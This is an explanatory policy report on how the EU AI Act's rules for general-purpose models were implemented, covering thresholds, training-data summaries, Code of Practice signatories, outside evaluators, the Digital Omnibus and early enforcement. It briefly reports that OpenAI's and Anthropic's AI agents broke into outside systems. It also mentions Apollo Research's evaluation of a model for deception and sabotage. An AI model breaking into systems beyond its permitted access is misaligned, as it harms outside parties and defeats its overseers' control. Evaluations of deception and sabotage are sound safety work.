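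The threshold catches a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, which is the French and German concern. Raising it would solve that problem, but the threshold already misses efficient models that are nearly as capable as the leaders, and it would then miss more of them. The Commission could use its existing powers to address both problems, by releasing models whose providers show that the models have fallen behind and by designating the few efficient models that matter. But each decision takes expert staff, and the AI Office has few. Providers of models below the threshold also have no duty to notify the Commission, so it would have to find those models itself.

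### Narrower or only usable?

For most companies, the guidelines made the 2024 text usable without changing whom it covers. A developer can now estimate whether the rules apply to it from the planned size of its model and dataset, which it could not do from the phrase "significant generality". The strict conditions for open source and the inclusion of some internal use mean the rules cover slightly more than they would under a lenient reading.

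The clearest narrowing of the rules' scope concerns companies that modify models. Under Recital 109, a company that fine-tunes a model has duties only for its own changes, which suggests the legislators expected some of these companies to have duties. Under the one-third rule, hardly any do. This is defensible because thousands of small firms would otherwise have had to write documentation that few people would read. Excluding distillation from the compute count is harder to defend, because the compute used for it plainly contributes to what a model can do.

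The unchanged threshold may matter more than either. The Act uses a fixed number to track something that changes over time, and it lets the Commission update that number. Each year the Commission leaves it unchanged, the presumption covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

### The training-data summary

The second document is the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets different levels of detail for the summary depending on where the data came from. Under Recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders and others to exercise their rights, but should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. The Commission received more than 430 responses to its first consultation, and then comments on a draft from 111 organisations and individuals.

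| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
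| Websites it crawled | Its crawlers and how they behave, the period, the kinds of sites, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Its own users | Whether it used their conversations with its AI or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that produced it, and information about any others |

The provider must also describe how it respected rights holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. Small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

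Providers report the size of their training data only in very broad ranges. For text, they tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. One model in the annex to the guidelines has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its provider would tick the same box as the provider of a far larger model.

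The summary can help rights holders start an enquiry, but it seldom proves that a company used a particular work. A newspaper whose website is listed learns that the company used content from the site, but not which articles. Nine out of ten domain owners will not find their site on a large company's list. The Commission recommends that companies tell domain owners on request whether they used material from a site, but this is voluntary.

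Even a large collection of books can go unnamed. If a company trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, it has to name only the datasets with more than 300 billion. A collection of two million books, at about 100,000 tokens each, would contain 200 billion, so a general description would be enough. The Commission requires little disclosure about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the contracts. That reasoning holds for a publisher that sold a licence, but it doesn't help an author who never heard about the sale. The template relieves authors of only part of the burden of proof that the European Writers' Council had complained about.

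Developers want to protect trade secrets. A company's choice of sources and the way it filters and mixes them can be a large part of its advantage, and competitors can also read a public summary. The template mostly meets this concern, since companies do not have to disclose individual works or the proportions of their data sources. The main exception is the domain list, which shows competitors where to look and gives website owners a written admission to take to court. Without the list, though, rights holders would learn almost nothing specific about the material that the company itself collected from the web.

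The template closely follows Recital 107, under which providers should list the main data collections and describe the rest in narrative form. The Commission itself set the thresholds for "sufficiently detailed" at 3% of a dataset category and 10% of domains, but gave no calculation for either figure.

The AI Office's checks are also limited. It can verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, demand corrections and impose fines, but it will not check whether a company used a particular work. Omissions will be hardest to spot for open-source models, because their developers do not have to keep the technical documentation that the Office could compare with the summary. Providers of models released before August 2025 may also leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to recover.

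The section on synthetic data could also help the officials who supervise systemic risk. A provider must name any model on the market whose outputs it used for distillation, so a summary can show that a small model was trained on the outputs of a much more capable one. The compute count for the 10^25 threshold does not reflect this, and the Commission could use the summaries to look for models worth designating.

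## Which companies signed the Code, which refused, and what they did afterwards

The AI Office asked companies with models already on the market to sign the Code before 1 August 2025, and on that day the European Commission announced that 26 had done so. The Commission's list from that week includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Aleph Alpha from Germany. Critics had blamed Mistral and Aleph Alpha for the 2023 campaign against binding rules for models. Many of the other signatories were little-known firms, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute. Companies without a systemic-risk model could also sign the safety chapter if they named the models they would apply it to.

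The list of signatories grew slightly and then shrank. In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 full signatories, including the newcomers Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company. By September the list had 21 names. Eight little-known firms, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, had disappeared, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission's page gives no reason. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the Office may also have removed firms that do not develop their own models.

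No large developer has withdrawn from the Code, and none of the major developers that initially stayed out has fully joined. Meta has refused to sign, xAI has accepted only the safety chapter, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek appear on none of the three lists.

### What signing brings and what refusing costs

In July 2025, the European Commission promised signatories more predictable supervision and less paperwork (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its questions and answers on signing describe what companies can expect if they decline. The last row of the table comes from Article 101 of the Act.

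| Subject | Signatory | Provider that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Can rely on the Code | Must report its own measures and explain why they are enough |
| Focus of supervision | Whether the company follows the Code | Whether its own measures meet the Act's duties |
| Requests from the AI Office | Fewer, because the Office already knows what the company does | Possibly more requests for information and for access to models, throughout a model's life |
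| Gaps in the first months | The Office assumes good faith and helps to close them | No such promise |
| Size of a fine | The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account | No such commitments to consider |

These benefits apply chapter by chapter, so xAI gets them only for safety.

The Commission suggests that a provider outside the Code could explain its measures through a "gap analysis" that compares them with those in the Code. If Varde, the fictional company from the earlier example, had not signed, it could take 30 days to answer customers who need information about its model, because the 14-day limit is in the Code and not in the Act. But it might have to tell the AI Office why 30 days is good enough. The Code thus influences companies that have rejected it, although the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act.

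### Meta's reasons and the replies

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, as saying that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He expected this overreach to hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. In the full statement, which the French law firm UGGC Avocats reproduces, he also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act.

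Kaplan did not name any specific measure or uncertainty, so his argument has to be tested on examples he did not choose. He had a point about scope. Article 55 does not require outside evaluators, but the safety chapter normally does. The chapter also covers models that a company uses only in-house, and the Act is unclear about those. Microsoft made the same argument about outside evaluation during the drafting but still signed.

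Signing the Code is voluntary, so a measure that goes beyond the Act legally binds only the companies that accept it. But the gap analysis may still require a company to justify leaving out a measure it considers excessive.

Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is less persuasive. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up a known way of proving compliance and must instead rely on the Act's "alternative adequate means", which nobody has defined. Signing does leave some questions open, especially in copyright, where a company can follow the Code in full and still lose a lawsuit. That may have mattered to Meta, which had trained Llama 3 on a database of pirated books, but a company that doesn't sign can be sued over the same books.

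Google signed although it shared the worry about innovation. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) quotes Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, who thought the final text came closer to Europe's economic goals but still feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI development there. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI said that the Code reinforced many of the safety and transparency measures it already had, which would mean that signing required little change.

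According to the European Commission, Meta signed the separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content, along with Google, OpenAI and Mistral, so it does not reject EU codes on principle. That code covers a different part of the Act and requires much less of signatories than the safety chapter of the general-purpose AI code.

### xAI and the Chinese developers

When xAI signed the safety chapter, it said in a post on X that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were overreach. Within months, its chatbot Grok had caused a scandal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes how, in late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and some used it to undress children and place them in sexualised positions. By her account, people generated and spread at least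 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on the platform this way.

The Commission is investigating the case under the Digital Services Act. It had no enforcement powers over model providers at the time, and the safety chapter would have been an awkward basis for action. None of the chapter's four mandatory risks covers such images, so xAI had to assess them only if it considered the risk systemic. In 2024 the drafters asked participants how the Code should treat this material and then left it off the mandatory list. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of the rules it has. The case supports better enforcement, but it also shows a gap in the chapter that xAI signed.

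xAI has been quicker to respond to a duty that binds it directly. According to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, the company, now called SpaceXAI, cited the AI Act when it announced invisible watermarks for Grok's text from 7 November 2026. The watermark lies in the model's choice of words, and a detector can recognise the pattern. Business customers around the world get it by default, but their administrators can switch it off for individual models, which makes it less useful to anyone trying to identify a text. The duty to mark AI-generated content is separate from the rules for models, so the watermark does not show how xAI meets the transparency and copyright duties it must prove by other means.

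The Chinese companies have the same duties as Meta for any model they place on the EU market. They have less reason to sign the Code if their models qualify for the open-source exemption, which removes most of what the transparency chapter covers. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, so these companies' absence from the Code matters most for Chinese models close to the frontier.

### The Signatory Taskforce

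Signatories also get regular access to the regulator through the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs the group, which first met on 30 January 2026. Most signatories have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members.

The members discuss how to apply the Code's commitments and exchange research, and they may comment on the Office's draft guidance. The Office must call a meeting at least once a year and may ask outsiders for their views. The Office took the idea from a similar group for the EU's code on disinformation.

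The Taskforce could matter a great deal, because the Code lets companies decide matters such as where to set their risk tiers, and the Office can narrow that choice through guidance. Signatories can comment on drafts early and in person, while Meta and civil society groups have to wait for the public consultation, which the Taskforce does not replace. During the drafting of the Code, campaigners complained that they never received the minutes of the companies' private workshops. For the Taskforce, the Office has published the rules of procedure and member list, and has promised to register meetings and publish summaries. The summaries will be general and leave out commercial secrets, so outsiders will learn which subjects came up but perhaps not which company argued for what.

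### What the companies published

The most important evidence of compliance is confidential, because signatories send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the drafting, has pointed out that the Code says little about when the summaries must appear. People outside the Office have to judge the first year mainly from what companies chose to publish.

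Many of the companies' safety frameworks are older than the Code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, cites 2025 frameworks by Amazon, Cohere and Google DeepMind. Cohere's dates from February, five months before the final Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' existing practices with the Code's safety measures. That baseline is needed to see what the Code has changed, since a company that published a framework before signing would probably have kept it without the Code.

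OpenAI provides the clearest example of a change. In May 2026, ten months after it decided to sign, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the Code and a California law on advanced AI. It covers all four of the Code's mandatory risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its own Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so it probably included manipulation because regulators require it. The company still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its safety work and says that it goes further than the law in places.

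OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, cites the company's pre-release tests, the system cards it publishes with major models and its work with outside experts, all practices it says it has followed "for years". The system cards may be the closest thing the public has to a Model Report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a major model, with cuts where needed to protect safety or intellectual property. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office more than this, including samples of raw test data.

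Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed several of them. Much less public information is available about most of the other signatories, including Mistral, the leading European developer.

Companies may also have been unsure what some commitments required. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* examined the rules on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. It includes a detailed checklist for assigning the Code's four roles, from board oversight to internal audit, because companies most needed clarification on this. The report appeared 15 months after the Code, when signatories should already have described these roles in their Frameworks.

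### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluation was the most disputed part of the safety chapter, and it has grown quickly since. The practice predates the Code, as OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, among other things. In July 2026 Apollo Research's *Scheming research* added an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Apollo compared the model with earlier versions and looked for deception and sabotage.

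Meta has also accepted outside scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and published only what the company approved. It assessed the companies as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, whereas the Code ties most outside evaluation to the release of a particular model. METR's approach can therefore cover models that are never released, which the Code's evaluators may not see. Three signatories and one company that had refused the Code took part on the same terms, so signing was not a condition for this openness.

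In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) begins with two commitments from the previous month, neither of them European: Anthropic's own pledge to accept stronger outside assessment, and a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's definition of independence resembles the Code's in ruling out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but auditors in many fields use similar tests, so this is weak evidence that the Code influenced it.

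OpenAI signed the same accord, so it made the same promise about independent auditors or evaluators. Nobody seems to have credited the Code for that promise either. OpenAI already supports independent tests, in which it lets outside teams apply their own methods in open-ended work.

The White House accord divides the companies differently from the Code. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The accord promises independent audits, and Meta signed it a little over a year after rejecting the Code, which requires outside evaluation. Under the accord, however, no regulator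 can demand proof. In June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for a voluntary review that OpenAI and Google had already joined (Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

Private evaluators depend on the company that admits them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also cites METR's statement that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, which he thinks would disqualify a financial auditor. The Code's definition of independence covers financial, operational and management ties, but not social ones.

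METR's first major report after it gained this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), partly supports him. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. However, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It did so prominently, so readers know how much is missing.

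The AI Office could learn more than the public here, since the law lets it demand confidential documents from a provider. But it would have to ask, because METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and the final Code no longer lists the automation of AI research as a separate risk. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, supports access but thinks it is not enough, because companies also decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena wants a public taxonomy to make these choices visible without prescribing them. This would help the Office compare companies, which is hard while each uses its own definitions.

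### Whether signing has made a difference

For the first year, the Commission had little opportunity to treat signatories and others differently, because it could not yet use its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls supervision before August 2026 very cooperative. He writes that when the first formal requests went out on 24 August, the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Office uses the Code as its standard for all providers, as Meta might have feared.

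Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen would not say which companies had received those requests, which concerned security and copyright. The only recipients named since are OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole Code. After the two companies' AI agents broke into outside systems, the Office found the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, Uuk notes.

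Both companies faced close questioning even though they had signed. But incidents this serious would have led to questions for any provider, so they are a poor test of how the Office normally treats signatories. Comparing the requests sent to Meta with those sent to a signatory that has had no such incident would be a better test. The Commission does not seem to have published figures on these requests.

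## The Digital Omnibus: what was delayed and what was left alone

Mistral had signed the Code of Practice by 1 August 2025. Four weeks earlier, its chief executive had joined the heads of ASML, Philips, Siemens and dozens of other European companies in asking the Commission to suspend much of the Act for two years. Their letter covered the duties for general-purpose AI models, due in August 2025, and those for high-risk AI systems, due a year later, according to Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). The executives complained that the Code "has yet to be released", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Two days before the letter, a group of founders and investors had also called for a pause because the Code was late, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

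The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, although several member states had also pressed for a pause (Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025)). He said the deadlines were set in law. The Commission would consider flexibility only on the voluntary Code, whose implementation might slip to the end of 2025, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

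The refusal was narrower than it sounded, because the Commission was already planning to simplify its digital laws, including the AI Act. On 9 July, more than 50 civil society groups, experts and academics asked the Commission not to use the simplification to delay or reopen the Act (Open Future, *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act*, 2025).

In the autumn the Commission asked for evidence and received 513 responses. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a split over the high-risk rules, with business associations asking for later dates and campaign groups opposing a delay. Small companies mostly wanted guidance and practical tools, and cared less about changing the law. In October the EU's heads of government urged the Commission to move quickly on simplification.

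On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, together with a second omnibus on data and cybersecurity. (An omnibus amends several laws at once.) The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk rules mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards that companies were supposed to follow, and member states were late in naming the authorities and certification bodies that were supposed to check compliance.

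The European Commission called the changes "technical in nature" in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) and did not carry out an impact assessment. Niestadt notes that the Commission expected savings of up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure that staff understand the AI they use.

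### From proposal to law

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the amendment was in force by then, so the negotiators had little time. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees approved theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Both positions set fixed dates for the rules to apply. The Commission had proposed a countdown that would begin once it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, with a final date in case they were not.

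A dispute over AI in products that already have their own safety laws delayed a deal expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Business associations had complained that manufacturers would have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. On 7 May, negotiators agreed to exempt machinery from most of the Act and to require the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can switch off individual requirements of the Act where the product's own law protects people equally well.

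Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The Council approved it on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to postpone.

| Subject | 2024 text | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
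|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that support is available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
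| Relief for smaller companies | Lower fines and simpler paperwork for small and medium-sized companies | Extended to "small mid-caps" | Extended to small mid-caps, but without lower fines for banned practices |
| Prohibitions | Eight practices, including social scoring | No additions | Adds AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
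| Duties of model providers | From 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The fixed dates for high-risk systems are the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Companies now know when they must be ready, but the rules can no longer take effect sooner if the standards are ready early.

Parliament's committees wanted to delay the marking requirement by three months and the Council wanted six, and the negotiators settled on four. The delay covers only the hidden marks that let software recognise AI-generated content. Other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, were not postponed (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator).

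Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. If such a company with a turnover of €140 million breaks the rules for high-risk systems, the maximum fine is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which is €4.2 million. Previously it was the higher of the two, €15 million. The change applies only to fines under the part of the Act that deals with AI systems, so a model developer of the same size still risks a fine of up to €15 million for breaching the model rules.

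### The new prohibition

The Council and Parliament added the ban on sexual images in the months after users of X had used Grok to undress people in photos. The Commission had not proposed it. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material out of a general system without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material.

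The second part of the test closely fits the Grok case. An ordinary user could make the images by asking, so a regulator would have to decide whether xAI's safeguards were adequate. The preamble points to the state of the art as the measure. The ban closes part of the gap that the Code's safety chapter left for such images, but it applies only to AI systems. A developer that publishes only a model's parameters, without an application around them, could argue that it has not placed an AI system on the market.

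### The AI Office as supervisor of chatbots

The Omnibus also changed who supervises AI systems. The 2024 text already let the AI Office supervise a system built on a model from the same provider. The amended Article 75 makes the Office solely responsible for supervising such systems, including those built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. It also gives the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines. These are the services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the Digital Services Act regulates most strictly.

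National authorities keep four kinds of system that would otherwise fall to the Office because one company made both system and model:

- systems related to products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys;
- systems used in critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

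The Commission had proposed only the exception for products. The Council wanted national governments to keep responsibility for sensitive state functions and finance, where specialised supervisors already exist.

If the fictional company Varde offers a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a Dutch retailer builds a shopping assistant on Varde's model, the Dutch authority supervises the assistant and the Office supervises only the model. If Varde sells a diagnostic device that runs on its model, the national authorities for medical devices supervise the device. The Office supervises Grok inside X on both grounds, because the same group makes the model and runs the platform.

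The Office's exclusive competence covers companies that use such a system only if they belong to the provider's group. An employer that uses Varde's chatbot to sort job applications therefore answers to its national authority for how it uses the chatbot, while Varde answers to the Office for how it built it. An applicant who suspects discrimination may have to deal with both authorities.

The Commission had wanted to define the Office's enforcement powers later, in an implementing act, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law. The Office can demand information, order access to a system and make a company keep its records. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy files, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary.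 Companies can offer binding commitments to end a case. The Office can fine companies that do not comply and add penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The Commission's powers over models do not include inspecting premises. This limit may matter less than it seems when the same company makes both a chatbot and its model. The Office may use what it collects in an inspection "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the rules for models. A company would probably object if the Office opened a case about its chatbot mainly to look for evidence about the model.

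Two provisions limit what the Office can do with platforms. The examination of an AI system inside a platform still starts with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. According to the preamble, the Commission's teams can use information gathered under that act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The Commission had argued for central supervision partly because the same department handles both laws, and the need for consent removes some of that advantage.

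National authorities that suspect a breach can ask the Office to act. The Office must tell them within four months whether it will, but it does not have to investigate. How many requests it can take up depends on hiring, which had barely begun when the law took effect.

### The case that it was a rollback

Under the 2024 text, makers of job-screening tools would have had to test their data for bias and make human oversight possible from August 2026. Those duties now start 16 months later, so an applicant whom a biased tool rejects in spring 2027 will not have that protection. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but they usually require the applicant to find out what went wrong before anyone has to show that the tool was sound.

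The high-risk rules may never apply to some tools, because Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the rules take effect until their design changes significantly. The exemption was in the 2024 text, but every month of delay adds systems to it. The new preamble also clarifies that selling a single unit in time exempts later copies of the same type and model. Software that changes often will lose the exemption sooner than, for example, a system built into a lift. Companies now have a reason to release a product before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes to its design.

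The delay also weakens a duty that the Omnibus left unchanged, which requires model providers to give information to companies that build on their models. A maker of recruitment software, for example, has no high-risk obligations to meet until December 2027, so it has less reason to insist on that information.

The critics' most serious point is about precedent, since companies have now seen that missing standards and a well-timed letter can help to postpone a rule they dislike. In July 2025 the Commission said that the deadlines were fixed by law, but in November it proposed to change the law, before the high-risk rules, the Act's largest part, had applied. The delay also gave more time to governments that had been late in appointing authorities. Niestadt warned that simplification could upset the balance struck in the original negotiations, and a wider review of all the EU's digital laws,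 which the Commission calls a fitness check, is still to come.

Campaigners also objected to how the Commission made the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Parliament had asked in September 2025 for an impact assessment with every legislative proposal. The Commission's reason for skipping one is weak, because the choice between a six-month and a sixteen-month delay is a matter of policy, and each option burdens different people.

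### The case that it was orderly simplification

Defenders of the delay argue that, without the Omnibus, companies would have had duties from 2 August 2026 whose technical details were unfinished. In some countries the responsible authorities would not have existed, and few bodies would have been available to certify products that need an outside certificate. Large companies could have hired lawyers to interpret the rules, but small ones might have ignored them or withdrawn their products. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extension reasonable, although he doubted that the Commission had an overall strategy.

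The Omnibus changed the Act's requirements much less than its deadlines. Fazlioglu judges in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach remain intact. The main exception is machinery, for which the Commission must reproduce the protection in another law.

Parliament and the Council also reversed or softened several of the Commission's ideas:

| Subject | What the Commission proposed | What the law now requires |
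|---|---|---|
| Systems in a sensitive area that the provider considers harmless | No public registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Only governments and the Commission would have to encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any particular level |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allowed where "necessary" | Allowed only where "strictly necessary" |

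Consumer groups and the EU's data protection authorities had opposed at least some of the Commission's changes on each of these subjects. "Rollback" is therefore a poor description of the final law if it means that the EU gave industry what it asked for. The chief executives had wanted a two-year delay for everything. The final law delayed the rules by 16 months for one group of high-risk systems and 12 months for the other, but did not delay the rules for models. It also added a new prohibition and gave a regulator the power to inspect.

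On balance, defenders of the delay are right that applying the high-risk rules on time, in August 2026, would have achieved little. The new deadline of December 2027 is harder to defend, because the European Union's legislators say in the preamble only that the Commission "should ensure" that standards and guidance are ready in time. If these are late again, companies will make the same argument for another delay and cite the first as precedent.

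### Why the rules for models survived

Nobody with the power to propose a delay to the model rules seems to have done so. The chief executives asked for one in a letter, which had no legal standing. The Commission's proposal mentions the model duties mainly to note that they already applied. Judging by Niestadt's account, neither the Council's position nor the committees' report included a delay. A member of Parliament may have tabled an amendment, but none reached the final text.

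For model providers, the rules on scope, duties, supervision, penalties and dates are the same as in the 2024 text. The Omnibus amends only one paragraph in the chapter on models, in Article 56. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity by approving it through an implementing act. The legislators reasoned that a code does not need such an act because it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Providers can still rely on the Code, and the separate power to impose common rules if a code fails remains.

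The Omnibus also allows model developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias in their models. Companies that supply a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access the buyer will get, and the Omnibus makes breaches of this rule punishable by a fine. This slight tightening will matter only when the high-risk rules apply.

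None of the institutions has explained at length why it left the model rules alone, but timing probably mattered most. By November 2025 the rules had applied for more than three months and 26 companies had signed the Code. Delaying them would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following, which is harder to defend than postponing rules that had not yet taken effect.

The argument about readiness did not hold for models either. The missing Code was published a week after the executives' letter. One regulator was responsible for the whole EU, so there were no national appointments to wait for.

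The 2024 text had also already given companies much of the extra time they wanted. Regnier made this point in July 2025, telling Euronews that even the end of that year would be well before the enforcement deadlines. The AI Office's promise of good faith gave signatories something close to a grace period without any change to the law.

The Omnibus gave the EU another reason to keep the model rules. Legislators justified the Office's new powers over chatbots by its existing responsibility for the underlying models, so it would have been odd to suspend the model rules while expanding those powers. The model rules also cost most European companies nothing, because few of them train such models.

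These reasons protected the rules in 2025 and 2026, but most of them concern timing and readiness, and would matter little if the fitness check were about whether the duties are worth having. For the time being the schedule did not change, and the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, as set out in the 2024 text.

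## The first months of enforcement

Before 2 August 2026 the Commission could only ask model providers to cooperate. Since then it has been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models, require changes and impose fines. The AI Office does most of the enforcement work.

### From questions to fines

A case normally starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask a company for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company can let its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible for what they write. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

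Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the company's answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies. The Office can also evaluate a model, without sending questions first, to investigate systemic risks at EU level, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.

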